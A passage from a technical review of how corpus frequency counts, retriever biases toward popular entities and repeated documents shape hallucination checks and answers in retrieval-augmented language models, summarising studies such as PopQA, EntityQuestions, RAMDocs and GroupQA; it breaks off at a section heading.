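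A falsehood that people often repeat word for word in print would pass both checks. "Vaccines cause autism", for example, appears both in articles that promote the claim and in articles that debunk it, so the co-occurrence count and the phrase count are both above zero. This is an inference from how the checks work, since no one appears to have tested them on popular misconceptions.

The nearest evidence is in *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025), which estimates how many documents in three training corpora support each of 12 disputed medical claims. Jia et al. found documents with both key terms within 200 characters of each other, had GPT-4o judge up to 100 per claim, and scaled up the results. In Dolma, the largest of the three corpora, every claim had an estimated 120 or more supporting documents, and the claim linking vaccines to autism had 46,000. A check that rejects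 only claims whose key terms never co-occur would therefore accept all 12.

The proportion of documents on each side of a claim may be more informative than the count. Among the Dolma documents that took a side, 31% supported a link between vaccines and autism, while 66% supported magnet therapy for arthritis. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal found that a model's tendency to repeat a claim followed this proportion more closely than it followed the number of supporting documents. This is weak evidence because it covers only 12 claims, but it fits the idea that claim frequency matters more than co-occurrence.

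A zero count also catches some kinds of invention better than others. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports that models described meetings between historical figures who were never alive at the same time. The two names rarely occurred in the same document, so a co-occurrence check would catch most of these errors. A count would be less reliable for the software packages that models invented when writing code. Of 73 package names that OLMo made up, 28 occur in its training corpus. Llama-3-70B made up 29, of which 21 occur in a corpus that its developers may have used. Some of these names belonged to files within someone's own project, and others to packages listed under a different name.

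### True claims with a count of zero

A zero count is good evidence that a name is invented. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) looked up equal numbers of real and made-up names in the Pile and found that most of the real names occurred there, while the made-up ones rarely did. A zero count is weaker evidence that a claim is false, because writers may have worded the claim differently.

QuCo-RAG matches exact strings, so a mention of "NYC" doesn't count toward "New York City". Min and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that an unnecessary search does less harm than an undetected error. They also expect that, in so large a corpus, related entities will appear together under some matching pair of names. That seems less likely for obscure entities. The average count was zero for 180 of the 1,000 questions in the frequency table, although the questions are based on Wikipedia. Some of these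 zeros may be due to the form of a name in the question, such as "Hypocrite (Film)".

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the mentions of each entity throughout English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They then searched for 1,000 entities both by name and by label. Searching by label found more correct mentions for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the kind of name search.

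Adding nicknames and abbreviations to the name search made the results worse. When the program retrieved many passages per entity and ignored capitalization, only 27% of them referred to the right one, compared with 84% for a search on the exact main name and over 97% for the labels. "Buffalo" can mean the city, the animal or the football team. Gottesman and colleagues judged at most 100 passages per entity and method, so for common entities the comparison mostly measures a search's accuracy, not how much it finds. In a check for zero co-occurrence, adding names would prevent some false alarms but let more false claims pass.

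Names from a short, well-defined list are easier to count. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) measures how often countries occur in the OLMo-2 corpus by adding up the counts for variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States". But a count of zero is unreliable even when software links each mention to an entity. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes zeros from its frequency analysis because they may mean either that the corpus doesn't mention the entity or that the software failed to recognise a mention.

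Some true claims are common only in unpublished text. The abbreviation AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") occurs 10,766 times in a set of hospital discharge notes. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma connect it with its meaning, and found none in the other two corpora. A check against either of those two would flag the correct expansion. A search would still have been useful, because every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this abbreviation wrong.

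Recent events pose a similar problem. A corpus from 2024 has no record of who won a tournament in 2025, so a correct statement about the winner may get a count of zero. If the names of a competitor and the tournament already occurred together for some other reason, a false statement that the competitor won would pass as easily as a true one. Updating the corpus helps only with events that happened before the update.

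### Looking up phrases in trillions of tokens

QuCo-RAG gets its counts from infini-gram, which Liu and colleagues built. Its index for the OLMo-2 corpus takes up about 28 terabytes of disk but needs no specialised chips. Anyone can query a public version that covers several corpora, the largest with 4.6 trillion tokens. For example, this version returns 2,349,754 occurrences of "University of Washington" in RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

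Counts of single phrases are exact, but co-occurrence counts may not be. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation, when a term has more than 50,000 matches, the program examines a random sample of 50,000 documents that contain it. This can produce a false zero, and the documentation gives "birds AND oil" as an example. Suppose five million documents contain one name, and 60 of them also contain a second name nearby. The sample covers 1% of the five million, so the chance that it includes none of the 60 is 0.99^60, or about 55%. A true claim about two famous entities could then fail the check even though the corpus supports it.

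Users can raise the limit to 500,000, as Jia and colleagues did in their experiment with medical diagnoses. They can also combine up to four alternative names with "OR". By default, the program counts two terms together only if they are within 100 tokens of each other, and the maximum is 1,000. QuCo-RAG's results changed little with this distance, with exact match varying by at most 1.4 points between 50 and 2,000 tokens.

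A newer version is slower but has a smaller index. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text and used it to make 46 terabytes searchable. Counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds. The program matches raw characters instead of tokens, so a search doesn't depend on how a model splits words. It counts single strings, which is enough for QuCo-RAG's phrase check but not for its co-occurrence check.

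Fewer true claims have a count of zero in a larger corpus, but a larger corpus is also more likely to contain a given falsehood or to mention the two names together for another reason. A check that accepts any count above zero therefore accepts more claims, both true and false, as the corpus grows.

### Do counts add anything to a model's confidence?

A developer can use counts as one piece of evidence among several instead of setting a threshold. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested this on answers from two models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using counts from RedPajama, the corpus Together AI trained them on. Two of their question sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, require the model to answer from memory, while the third, CoQA, gives it a passage that contains the answer.

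For each question and answer, they calculated:

- the average count of the question's token sequences, from one to five tokens long
- the average count of key phrases that GPT-4o extracted from the question
- the average count of the answer's single tokens and pairs of tokens
- the count of the whole answer

They also tried n-gram probabilities in place of these counts. Their measure of the model's confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

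None of the counts predicted errors as reliably as confidence did. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues found that the counts for the question ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On CoQA, these counts had no measurable relation to correctness. Very common answers were often wrong, apparently because the models had fallen back on stock phrases.

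They then trained classifiers to tell wrong answers from right ones, using equal numbers of each. The table shows the accuracy for the larger model with a confidence cut-off and with small decision trees, which combine a few yes-or-no tests.

| Question set | Confidence, cut-off | Confidence, tree | Confidence and counts, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
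| CoQA | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |

Counts added little on TriviaQA and CoQA. The gain on NQ-Open is large but uncertain, because the reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/165, which suggests five test runs with only 33 questions each. Part of the gain may also come from a formatting fault. The models sometimes wrote only "Q:" instead of an answer, and one branch of a tree that used n-gram probabilities separated out 57 wrong outputs, including several of these. A single line of code could catch the "Q:" outputs without a trillion-token index.

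The comparison also favours the counts because the classifiers that used them received the model's log-probability for the question as well, which the confidence-only classifiers did not. The counts therefore probably contribute less than they appear to in the table.

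## How retrieval favours well-known entities and widely repeated pages

Looking up a doubtful claim helps only if the search finds a page that shows whether it is true. In RAG, the retriever, which chooses the pages, can favour popular material even without frequency counts, partly because of how it scores text and partly because of what the collection contains.

### Matching words and comparing vectors

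The older kind of retriever matches words. In its simplest form, TF-IDF, it scores a passage d for a question q as

score(q, d) = Σ tf(t, d) × log(N / n_t), summed over the words t of the question

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, N is the number of passages in the collection, and n_t is the number that contain the word. Suppose "Furset" occurs in 10 of a million passages and "born" in 100,000. For the question "Where was Arve Furset born?", each "Furset" adds 11.5 to a passage's score and each "born" only 2.3, so the few passages about Furset rank highest. BM25, the usual word-matching method today, works similarly but gives less weight to repeated words and adjusts for passage length. Both methods handle rare names well, provided nobody else shares the name.

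A dense retriever compares meanings instead. A neural network turns the question into a vector, and the same network or a second one does this for each passage. The score is usually the dot product of the two vectors, so a passage can match without sharing any words with the question. Developers train the networks on questions paired with a passage that answers them, by minimising

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ]

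where s⁺ is the score of the right passage and each s⁻ is the score of a wrong one. The retriever learns to separate the passages that it sees in training, and these are mostly about well-known subjects. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, note that popular entities dominate Natural Questions, a common source of training pairs. A retriever trained on such questions gets little practice at telling one obscure person from another.

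### Copies, links and clicks

Even a retriever that does not favour popular text reflects the frequencies in its collection. Suppose that 40 independent pages support one answer and 10 support another, and that the retriever's scores favour neither side. If the system keeps the top five pages, there is a 31% chance that all five support the more common answer.

Exact copies of a text get the same score, so they rank together. If 40 sites carry the same press release and one page corrects it, the correction ranks either above all 40 copies or below them. Copying doesn't raise the press release's score, but if the copies rank above the correction, they fill the top five results unless the system removes duplicates.

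Web search engines can also use links and clicks to rank pages. Suppose two pages are equally good, but the first result gets 300 clicks a day and the second gets 150, because people tend to click whatever is at the top. A system that scores pages by their number of clicks will give the first page twice the score and keep it at the top.

### Where retrieval helps most

Despite these problems, retrieval is often most useful for obscure subjects, because models have memorised so little about them. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of facts, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 answered 19% correctly and a model with 20 billion parameters answered 16%. A model with only 2.7 billion parameters did better than GPT-3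 on these questions when given one passage from Contriever, a dense retriever.

Contriever raised GPT-3's accuracy on the whole set by 7 percentage points, but this net gain hides many new errors:

| GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with a passage | Share of questions | Passage contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

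The losses occurred mostly on questions about popular subjects, which GPT-3 already answered well without retrieval. The retriever had often fetched a page about someone or something else. When asked for the occupation of the singer-songwriter Michael Shelley, GPT-3 answered correctly from memory. Contriever then supplied a passage about a mathematician of the same name, and GPT-3 changed its answer. For a question about who directed the film *Black*, Contriever found a biography of a director called Noel Black. In such cases, the retriever may have found the wrong name without favouring the more famous one.

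Mallen and colleagues proposed adaptive retrieval, which searches only when the popularity of a question's subject is below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each kind of fact using three-quarters of the questions and tested it on the rest. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than the best method that treated all questions alike. For popular subjects, this version had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering, so not all of its gain over plain GPT-3 comes from choosing when to search.

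Like QuCo-RAG's first check, this method skips the search for popular subjects. It runs no search for a question about Einstein, even if the question concerns a myth that thousands of pages repeat. PopQA can't measure how much this matters, because its questions concern ordinary facts from a database and don't target misconceptions. The best threshold also depends on the model, and GPT-3 stored far fewer facts than current models do.

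### Rare facts about famous people

Some facts about famous people are obscure, which page views don't capture. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) used two counts for the 14,837 questions in their WiTQA dataset. They counted how often each subject appears in facts extracted from Wikipedia, and how often it appears with the relation in question, such as "educated at". The second count is closer to claim frequency, although it doesn't distinguish between possible answers.

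Splitting the questions at the median of each count gives four groups. BM25 did worst on rarely stated facts about well-known subjects, where its top passage contained the answer for less than 60% of questions. Word matching easily finds passages about a famous person, but there are so many that the one with the right fact is hard to pick out. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered without retrieval that George H. W. Bush went to Yale. When BM25 returned a passage about his presidential library, which is at Texas A&M University, GPT-3.5 answered Texas A&M instead.

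Large models did comparatively well from memory when only one of the two counts was low. When both were low, even GPT-4 struggled and retrieval generally helped. Using both counts to decide when to retrieve improved accuracy by up to 10.1%.

However, the benefit of skipping the search for popular facts depends on the retriever. BGE, a dense retriever trained partly on questions about Wikipedia, found a passage containing the answer more often than the models answered correctly from memory in all four groups. This comparison favours BGE, because a passage counts as correct if it contains the answer anywhere, even by accident. Still, a developer with a good retriever may gain more from improving how the model uses the retrieved passages than from skipping the search.

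### Namesakes and obscure names

Two studies from 2021 found that retrievers do worse on less popular subjects. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) built the AmbER sets, which contain questions about people or things that share a name. One question asks which musical instrument Abe Lincoln plays. It can only mean the musician, who plays the trombone, but the retriever BLINK ranked the president's article first and the musician's sixth.

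The table shows the results for questions about people. "Popular" means the person with the most page views among those who share the name, and "less popular" means the others.

| Retriever | Right article first: popular | Right article first: less popular | Namesake ranked above right article: popular | Namesake ranked above right article: less popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
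| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

TF-IDF also favoured the popular person, although it is not trained and so could not have learned who is famous. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular people have longer articles, in which the question's words occur more often. A shared name also removes the main strength of word matching, since the name no longer singles out one person. The questions were fair, since people who chose among three articles picked the right one almost every time.

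*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, by Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), found that word matching did much better than dense retrieval on simple questions about entities. Its EntityQuestions set covers 24 kinds of facts, with questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?". A search counted as successful if one of the top 20 passages contained the answer. DPR, a dense retriever trained on Natural Questions, scored 49.7% on EntityQuestions, while BM25, which matches words, scored 72.0%. On Natural Questions, DPR had scored 80.1% and BM25 64.4%. On the birthplace questions in EntityQuestions, DPR scored 25.4% and BM25 75.3%. DPR did well on the most common names but quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to frequency.

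Unfamiliar names were only part of the problem. When Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR on birthplace questions, its score on them rose to 73.9%, although the training and test facts had no words in common. DPR could evidently handle new names once it had learned what a birthplace question asks for. Most of the improvement came from retraining the network that encodes passages, since retraining only the network that encodes questions raised the score to just 45.4%. Training on birthplaces also made the retriever worse at other questions, and its score on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%.

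### Newer embedding models

Later dense retrievers are much better overall, but the gap between rare and common entities remains. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these retrievers on PopQA. The table shows how often the top ten passages contained the answer, grouped by the frequency of the entity in the question.

| Retriever | 10–100 | 100–10,000 | Over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
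| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| Gemma | 53.8% | 66.9% | 88.7% |
| Contriever, trained on random rare-entity questions | 66.8% | 70.0% | 82.7% |
| Contriever, trained on selected rare-entity questions (RPDR) | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

NV-Embed and Gemma use far larger networks than Contriever, but they improved on it by less than three points for the rarest entities. On EntityQuestions, they scored 48.4% and 49.3% in the rarest group, about level with BM25's 48.3%, so BM25's lead for the rarest entities is not universal.

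The last two rows suggest that training data is a large part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues generated questions about rare entities from a database and used them to retrain Contriever. For RPDR, they kept only questions that a second network could reconstruct from Contriever's vectors, expecting these to be easier to learn. But a random selection of the generated questions provided about two-thirds of the gain for the rarest entities. Some of the improvement may also come from practice with the question format, as with DPR, because the training questions used fixed templates similar to PopQA's.

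An entity can be hard to retrieve without being obscure. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) took pairs of entities linked in a database, such as a church and Romanesque architecture, and used one to search for the other among 800 candidates, the rest of which had no direct link to the query. The retriever Contriever placed the right entity in the top 50 only about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing. Across eight retrievers, a simple program could partly predict from an entity's vector how often searches would find it, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78. This points to a systematic weakness, but the main results don't separate popular entities from rare ones.

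A passage's form also affects its ranking. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that passages that are short, mention the subject early or match the query's wording can outrank passages containing factual evidence. A short page that repeats a myth in the question's words might therefore rank above a longer page that explains why the myth is false.

### Searching for an answer the retriever already knows

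The tests so far mostly concern the popularity of the question's subject. A dense retriever can also favour a familiar answer, because developers usually build it from a language model that has already learned many facts. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers for this bias using pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer. For a question about Mukul Roy's citizenship, one sentence named India and the other Bulgaria. They used only pairs in which the retriever's underlying model gave the expected answer a higher probability than the alternative.

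DPR gave the sentence with the expected answer a higher score in 62.5% of cases, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding did so in 94.6%. A retriever that scored sentences only on the subject and the relation would favour neither. The difference in scores tended to be larger when the model itself leaned more strongly toward the expected answer, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52.

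In a harder test, one sentence gave the expected answer but stated the wrong relation, such as place of birth when the question asked about citizenship. The other stated the right relation but gave a different answer. Qwen3-Embedding still ranked the first sentence higher 65% of the time. Preferring the expected answer, such as India over Bulgaria, can be useful, because that answer was true and the alternative was usually false.

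Questions with several correct answers provide a fairer test, since no answer is more correct than another. Avigad and colleagues used a set of such questions, QAMPARI, to compare how retrievers ranked passages for an answer the model knew and passages for answers it was unlikely to produce. All eight retrievers favoured the known answer, which is the clearest sign of popularity bias here. But a familiar answer probably also has more passages in the collection, which would improve its best rank even with an unbiased retriever.

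If the effect is real, RAG is a weaker check on a model's memory than it appears. A retriever and an answering model trained on similar text may have learned the same error, and the search would then tend to return pages that support it.

### English and other languages

A similar question is whether multilingual retrievers prefer "high-resource" languages, such as English, which have a lot of text available. To keep the amount of text equal across languages, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025), in *Faux Polyglot*, invented a festival and a war and translated documents about them into English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. On average, 68% of the top ten documents retrieved were in the language of the question, compared with the roughly 20% expected if language made no difference.

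When no document was in the question's language, the retrievers did not all favour English. One of OpenAI's newer embedding models favoured English for German, Chinese and Hindi questions, but an older one favoured Arabic. The preference for high-resource languages was clearer, though still modest, after retrieval, when models wrote their answers. When the foreign-language document was in English, they drew on it 49% of the time, compared with 40% when it was in Arabic.

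Other studies had found that retrievers favour English, but Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, argue that the benchmarks distort such measurements, including a measure that two of them had developed. In their data, English Wikipedia held the passage marked as correct for 73% of the questions, while each of six other languages did so for 0.5% to 1.4%. A retriever may therefore have returned mostly English pages because those pages contained the answers. However, the labels come from a benchmark built on English Wikipedia, so a Korean article stating the same fact may not have been marked as correct.

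Park and colleagues then tried to remove these influences statistically. They predicted each preference score from several factors, including how many answers each language contained, and kept what the prediction left unexplained:

corrected score = raw score − predicted score + average raw score

Before the correction, English scored higher than the question's own language for five of seven other languages. Afterwards it did so only for French, Italian and Spanish. For Spanish questions, English's lead shrank from 6.1 points to 2.5. The paper's claim that the preference for English largely disappears is therefore somewhat too strong.

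The correction may also remove too much. One of the factors it adjusts for is each language's share of the top 50 results, which is very close to the preference under study. Its correlation with the raw score was at least 0.99. Subtracting its effect would shrink a real preference for English along with a false one.

The simpler point, that more of the answers are in English documents, is more convincing, and translating the questions into English shows its practical effect. Translation raised Qwen3-235B's answer score from 37.5 to 59.5 for Chinese questions, but lowered it from 63.8 to 60.7 for German ones. A Chinese reader may therefore depend on English sources even if the retriever itself doesn't favour English.

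### When generated text returns to the corpus

The collection can also shift towards popular answers. People publish text written by models, search engines index it, and developers gather it for training. A popular answer then appears on more pages the next time someone searches or trains a model, although nobody has found new evidence for it.

Suppose that 60% of the relevant assertions in a corpus make a certain claim. A model learns the shares exactly, then squares and rescales them, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does. It makes the claim in 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of its outputs. If the next corpus consists of 70% old text and 30% model output, the claim's share becomes 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.69, or 0.63. For any share s, the rule is

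new share = 0.7 × s + 0.3 × s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

The share is 0.66 after one more round and 0.70 after two. The table's middle column continues this calculation. In the last column, the 70% is instead always human writing in which the claim's share stays at 0.60.

| Round | 70% from the previous corpus | 70% from human writing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
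| 3 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

In the first case, the competing claim almost disappears. In the second, the popular claim's share levels off at about 65%, because the human writing keeps lowering it. The danger depends heavily on whether people keep writing independently and whether developers can still find what they write. Like a frequency prior, the loop favours the popular claim whether or not it is true.

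The growth comes from the squaring, because a model that reproduced the shares exactly would leave them unchanged on average. But retrieval can have nearly the same effect as squaring. If a system picks five passages at random from a corpus where 60% make the claim, and the model follows the majority, it repeats the claim 68% of the time. The loop can then run without retraining if the system's answers end up in its own index. Software that looks for duplicates would miss many of these answers because they are worded differently each time.

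Users may add to the loop if they stop asking about obscure subjects after getting bad answers, which would leave developers with even fewer such questions to train on. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a motivation for their work but don't test it.

Rare facts can also vanish by chance, even if the model doesn't favour common ones. Suppose one passage in 10,000 states a fact, and a model that reproduces this proportion writes 10,000 new passages. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, the fact survives with a smaller share in a new corpus that is 70% old text, but a model trained only on the new passages can't learn it.

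## How models weigh many passages against one

After a search, the model has to answer from passages that may disagree. Suppose four of five passages give one date of birth for a painter and the fifth gives another. A model that only counts passages will choose the first date, even if all four repeat the same obituary or the fifth quotes the birth record. Judging the passages instead of counting them might reveal either fact, and it matters most when copies of one page fill the top search results.

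### Two right answers with unequal support

Counting passages can also hide correct answers when a question has more than one. Asked when Michael Jordan was born, a system should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor of the same name. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a set of 500 such questions. Each question has up to three right answers and comes with five or six documents on average. Some documents are irrelevant, and others contain a false answer that the researchers inserted. A response is correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one.

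To isolate the effect of the number of documents, Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two right answers and used only accurate, relevant documents. One answer always had a single document, while the other had one, two or three. When Llama 3.3 70B read all the documents in one prompt, its score fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew. Wang and colleagues think the model increasingly dropped the answer with less support. That is plausible, but the extra documents also made the prompt longer, and the test included no comparison that added the same amount of text while keeping support equal. The fall is also modest, because a model that reported only the majority answer would have failed every question with unequal support.

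False documents lowered the score much more. In a second test, each of the two right answers had one document, and the researchers added up to three documents supporting the same false answer. The score fell by 46%. The strict scoring explains part of this, because a response that gives both right answers but also mentions the false one counts as wrong. The false documents were also hard to recognise, because they were ordinary pages with one name or date replaced. A careful reader with no knowledge of the subject might reasonably believe three such pages over one correct page.

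### One agent per document

Wang and colleagues also proposed a method, MADAM-RAG, that is meant to stop the number of documents from deciding the answer:

1. Each document goes to a separate agent, which is a copy of the same language model. The agent answers the question from that document alone.
2. An aggregator, also a language model, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
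3. Each agent reads the aggregator's text and keeps or revises its own answer.
4. The second and third steps repeat until no agent changes its answer, for at most three rounds.

The first step ensures that a lone document gets a full reading. The number of agents giving each answer can still affect the second step, because the aggregator may receive "1998" from three agents and "1963" from only one.

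In the test with two right answers, MADAM-RAG's score fell less than ordinary prompting's. Wang and colleagues report its average variance as 3.33, a typical deviation of about 1.8 points if the unit is squared percentage points. MADAM-RAG also lost accuracy as they added false documents, but it scored higher than the other methods at each level. The table shows its results on the full RAMDocs set and on FaithEval, where each question has one right answer and the documents conflict.

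| Model | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 34.4% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6% | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 28.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |

Llama's gain on RAMDocs is nine questions out of 500. The gains on FaithEval are large, but about two-thirds of Llama's came from reading the documents separately and combining the answers, before any debate. Llama scored 37.8% after that first round and 43.1% after three.

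*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) examined when debate between agents helps. Some agents received a misleading passage, while the others relied on what they already knew. Debate was no better than a majority vote among separate answers when one agent in three had the misleading passage, but it raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points over voting when most of them had it. Debate can therefore lead a group to the right answer even when only a minority starts with it, at least on questions of common sense, general knowledge and morals. It would probably help less with an obscure fact, because the agents without the false passage would know nothing that contradicts it.

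*X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), a Chinese-English adaptation, suggests that this kind of method can also be fragile. It reports 97% accuracy on a controlled set of conflicting documents, but only 30% on a sample of 100 questions where rule-based answer extraction failed completely. Two simpler methods did better on that sample.

### Contested questions

RAMDocs has only a few documents per question. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, which has larger groups of real web pages. It contains 15,058 documents for 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Naphade searched Google for both the positive and the negative statement, so the two sides have about the same number of documents overall, though not for each question.

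After reading all the documents for a question, four models agreed with the majority of the documents in 68% to 73% of cases. Their answers weren't necessarily wrong, since many of the questions have no agreed answer and the majority may have the better case. The models may also have held many of these views before reading the documents. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer on only 12% of the questions and ended up agreeing with the majority on 69%, so it must have agreed with the majority on at least 57% beforehand, perhaps because the same views were common in its training text.

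According to the paper's text, the documents raised Llama's average probability of "yes" by 0.074, but the table shows a rise of only 0.007, from 0.681 to 0.688. This average is a poor measure anyway, because shifts toward "yes" on some questions cancel shifts toward "no" on others. Naphade defines a better measure, the average size of the shift in either direction, but reports a value of 0.0074 for Llama, almost the same as the difference in the table. Llama changed its answer on 12% of the questions, so its average shift could hardly be this small, and opposite shifts may have cancelled here too. Naphade's finding that larger models respond less to documents relies on this measure and is therefore uncertain.

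In another experiment, Naphade tested repetition directly on 200 questions by giving the models up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer. These were either distinct documents or another language model's paraphrases of a single document.

| Model | Answers changed by distinct documents | Answers changed by paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
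| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 (FL) | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct documents did in all four models, although they added no evidence. But when a model changed its answer, it needed more paraphrases than distinct documents to do so (last two columns). For Llama, one or two distinct documents were more effective than the same number of paraphrases, but with larger numbers, paraphrases were more effective. So a second independent document is more persuasive than a rewording of the first, but further rewordings still have an effect.

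The advantage of paraphrases may come partly from the experiment's design. GroupQA averages fewer than five documents per side of a question, so distinct documents probably often ran out before the limit of ten, while a language model can always write another paraphrase. The paraphrases may also have been clearer than the web pages, since an automated judge rated three-quarters of the documents as weak evidence.

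Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained one document for each answer. The models changed their answers less often, and distinct documents now influenced Llama more than paraphrases did. The smaller models did not consistently show this pattern. A search that returns ten versions of one claim therefore probably does more harm if it also misses the page that disputes the claim.

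Asking a model what influenced its answer is not a reliable check. Llama identified the document whose removal would most change its answer on only 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among roughly nine documents per question. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their average probabilities by less than half a percentage point.

### Repeated text and separate sources

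GroupQA omits the documents' sources, so the models couldn't directly tell whether ten documents came from ten publishers or one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, named the sources and varied the amount of repeated text. They gave 13 open models two tables about the same invented person, place or thing. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality. When one table was attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user, most models favoured the agency's version.

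The researchers then strengthened the social media version in three ways:

| Change | Average shift in probability |
|---|---|
| A second user posts the same table, which appears twice | 34 points |
| The names of both users appear above a single table | 6 points |
| The same user's table appears twice | 30 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media version when a second user's table appeared in full, but they kept to the government's version when only the second user's name was added above the first table. Repeating one user's table had almost as much effect as adding a second user, so the models evidently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Instructing them to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore their original preferences. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations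 and social media accounts with more followers.

In these tests, the models had to choose between two answers without reasoning step by step. Results from a different task are more complicated. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked four models whether claims were true, using invented people so the models couldn't rely on memory. The table shows how many of 80 false claims the models accepted.

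| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

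The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate did not rise by a statistically significant amount when one report became three copies, and with the note it accepted none of the claims. But it accepted all of them when three outlets used different words, and it still accepted 36% when a note said that these were rewrites of one story. A publisher can therefore mislead a model that discounts exact copies by rewriting the story.

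More copies did not always make a claim more convincing. With ten copies, Llama accepted 44% of the false claims and phi4 accepted 50%, fewer than each accepted with three. Some of phi4's decline came from answers that hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. The models also accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the test measures how readily they believe reports. Believing a single report that nothing contradicts is often reasonable.

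The two studies also produced different results for Llama 3.2 3B. Repetition by a single source swayed the model in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, but in this study it accepted none of the false claims after seeing three copies from one outlet. Choosing between two tables is a different task from deciding whether a claim is true, so neither result establishes a fixed rule for how the model treats repetition.

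### Weak sources against an authoritative one

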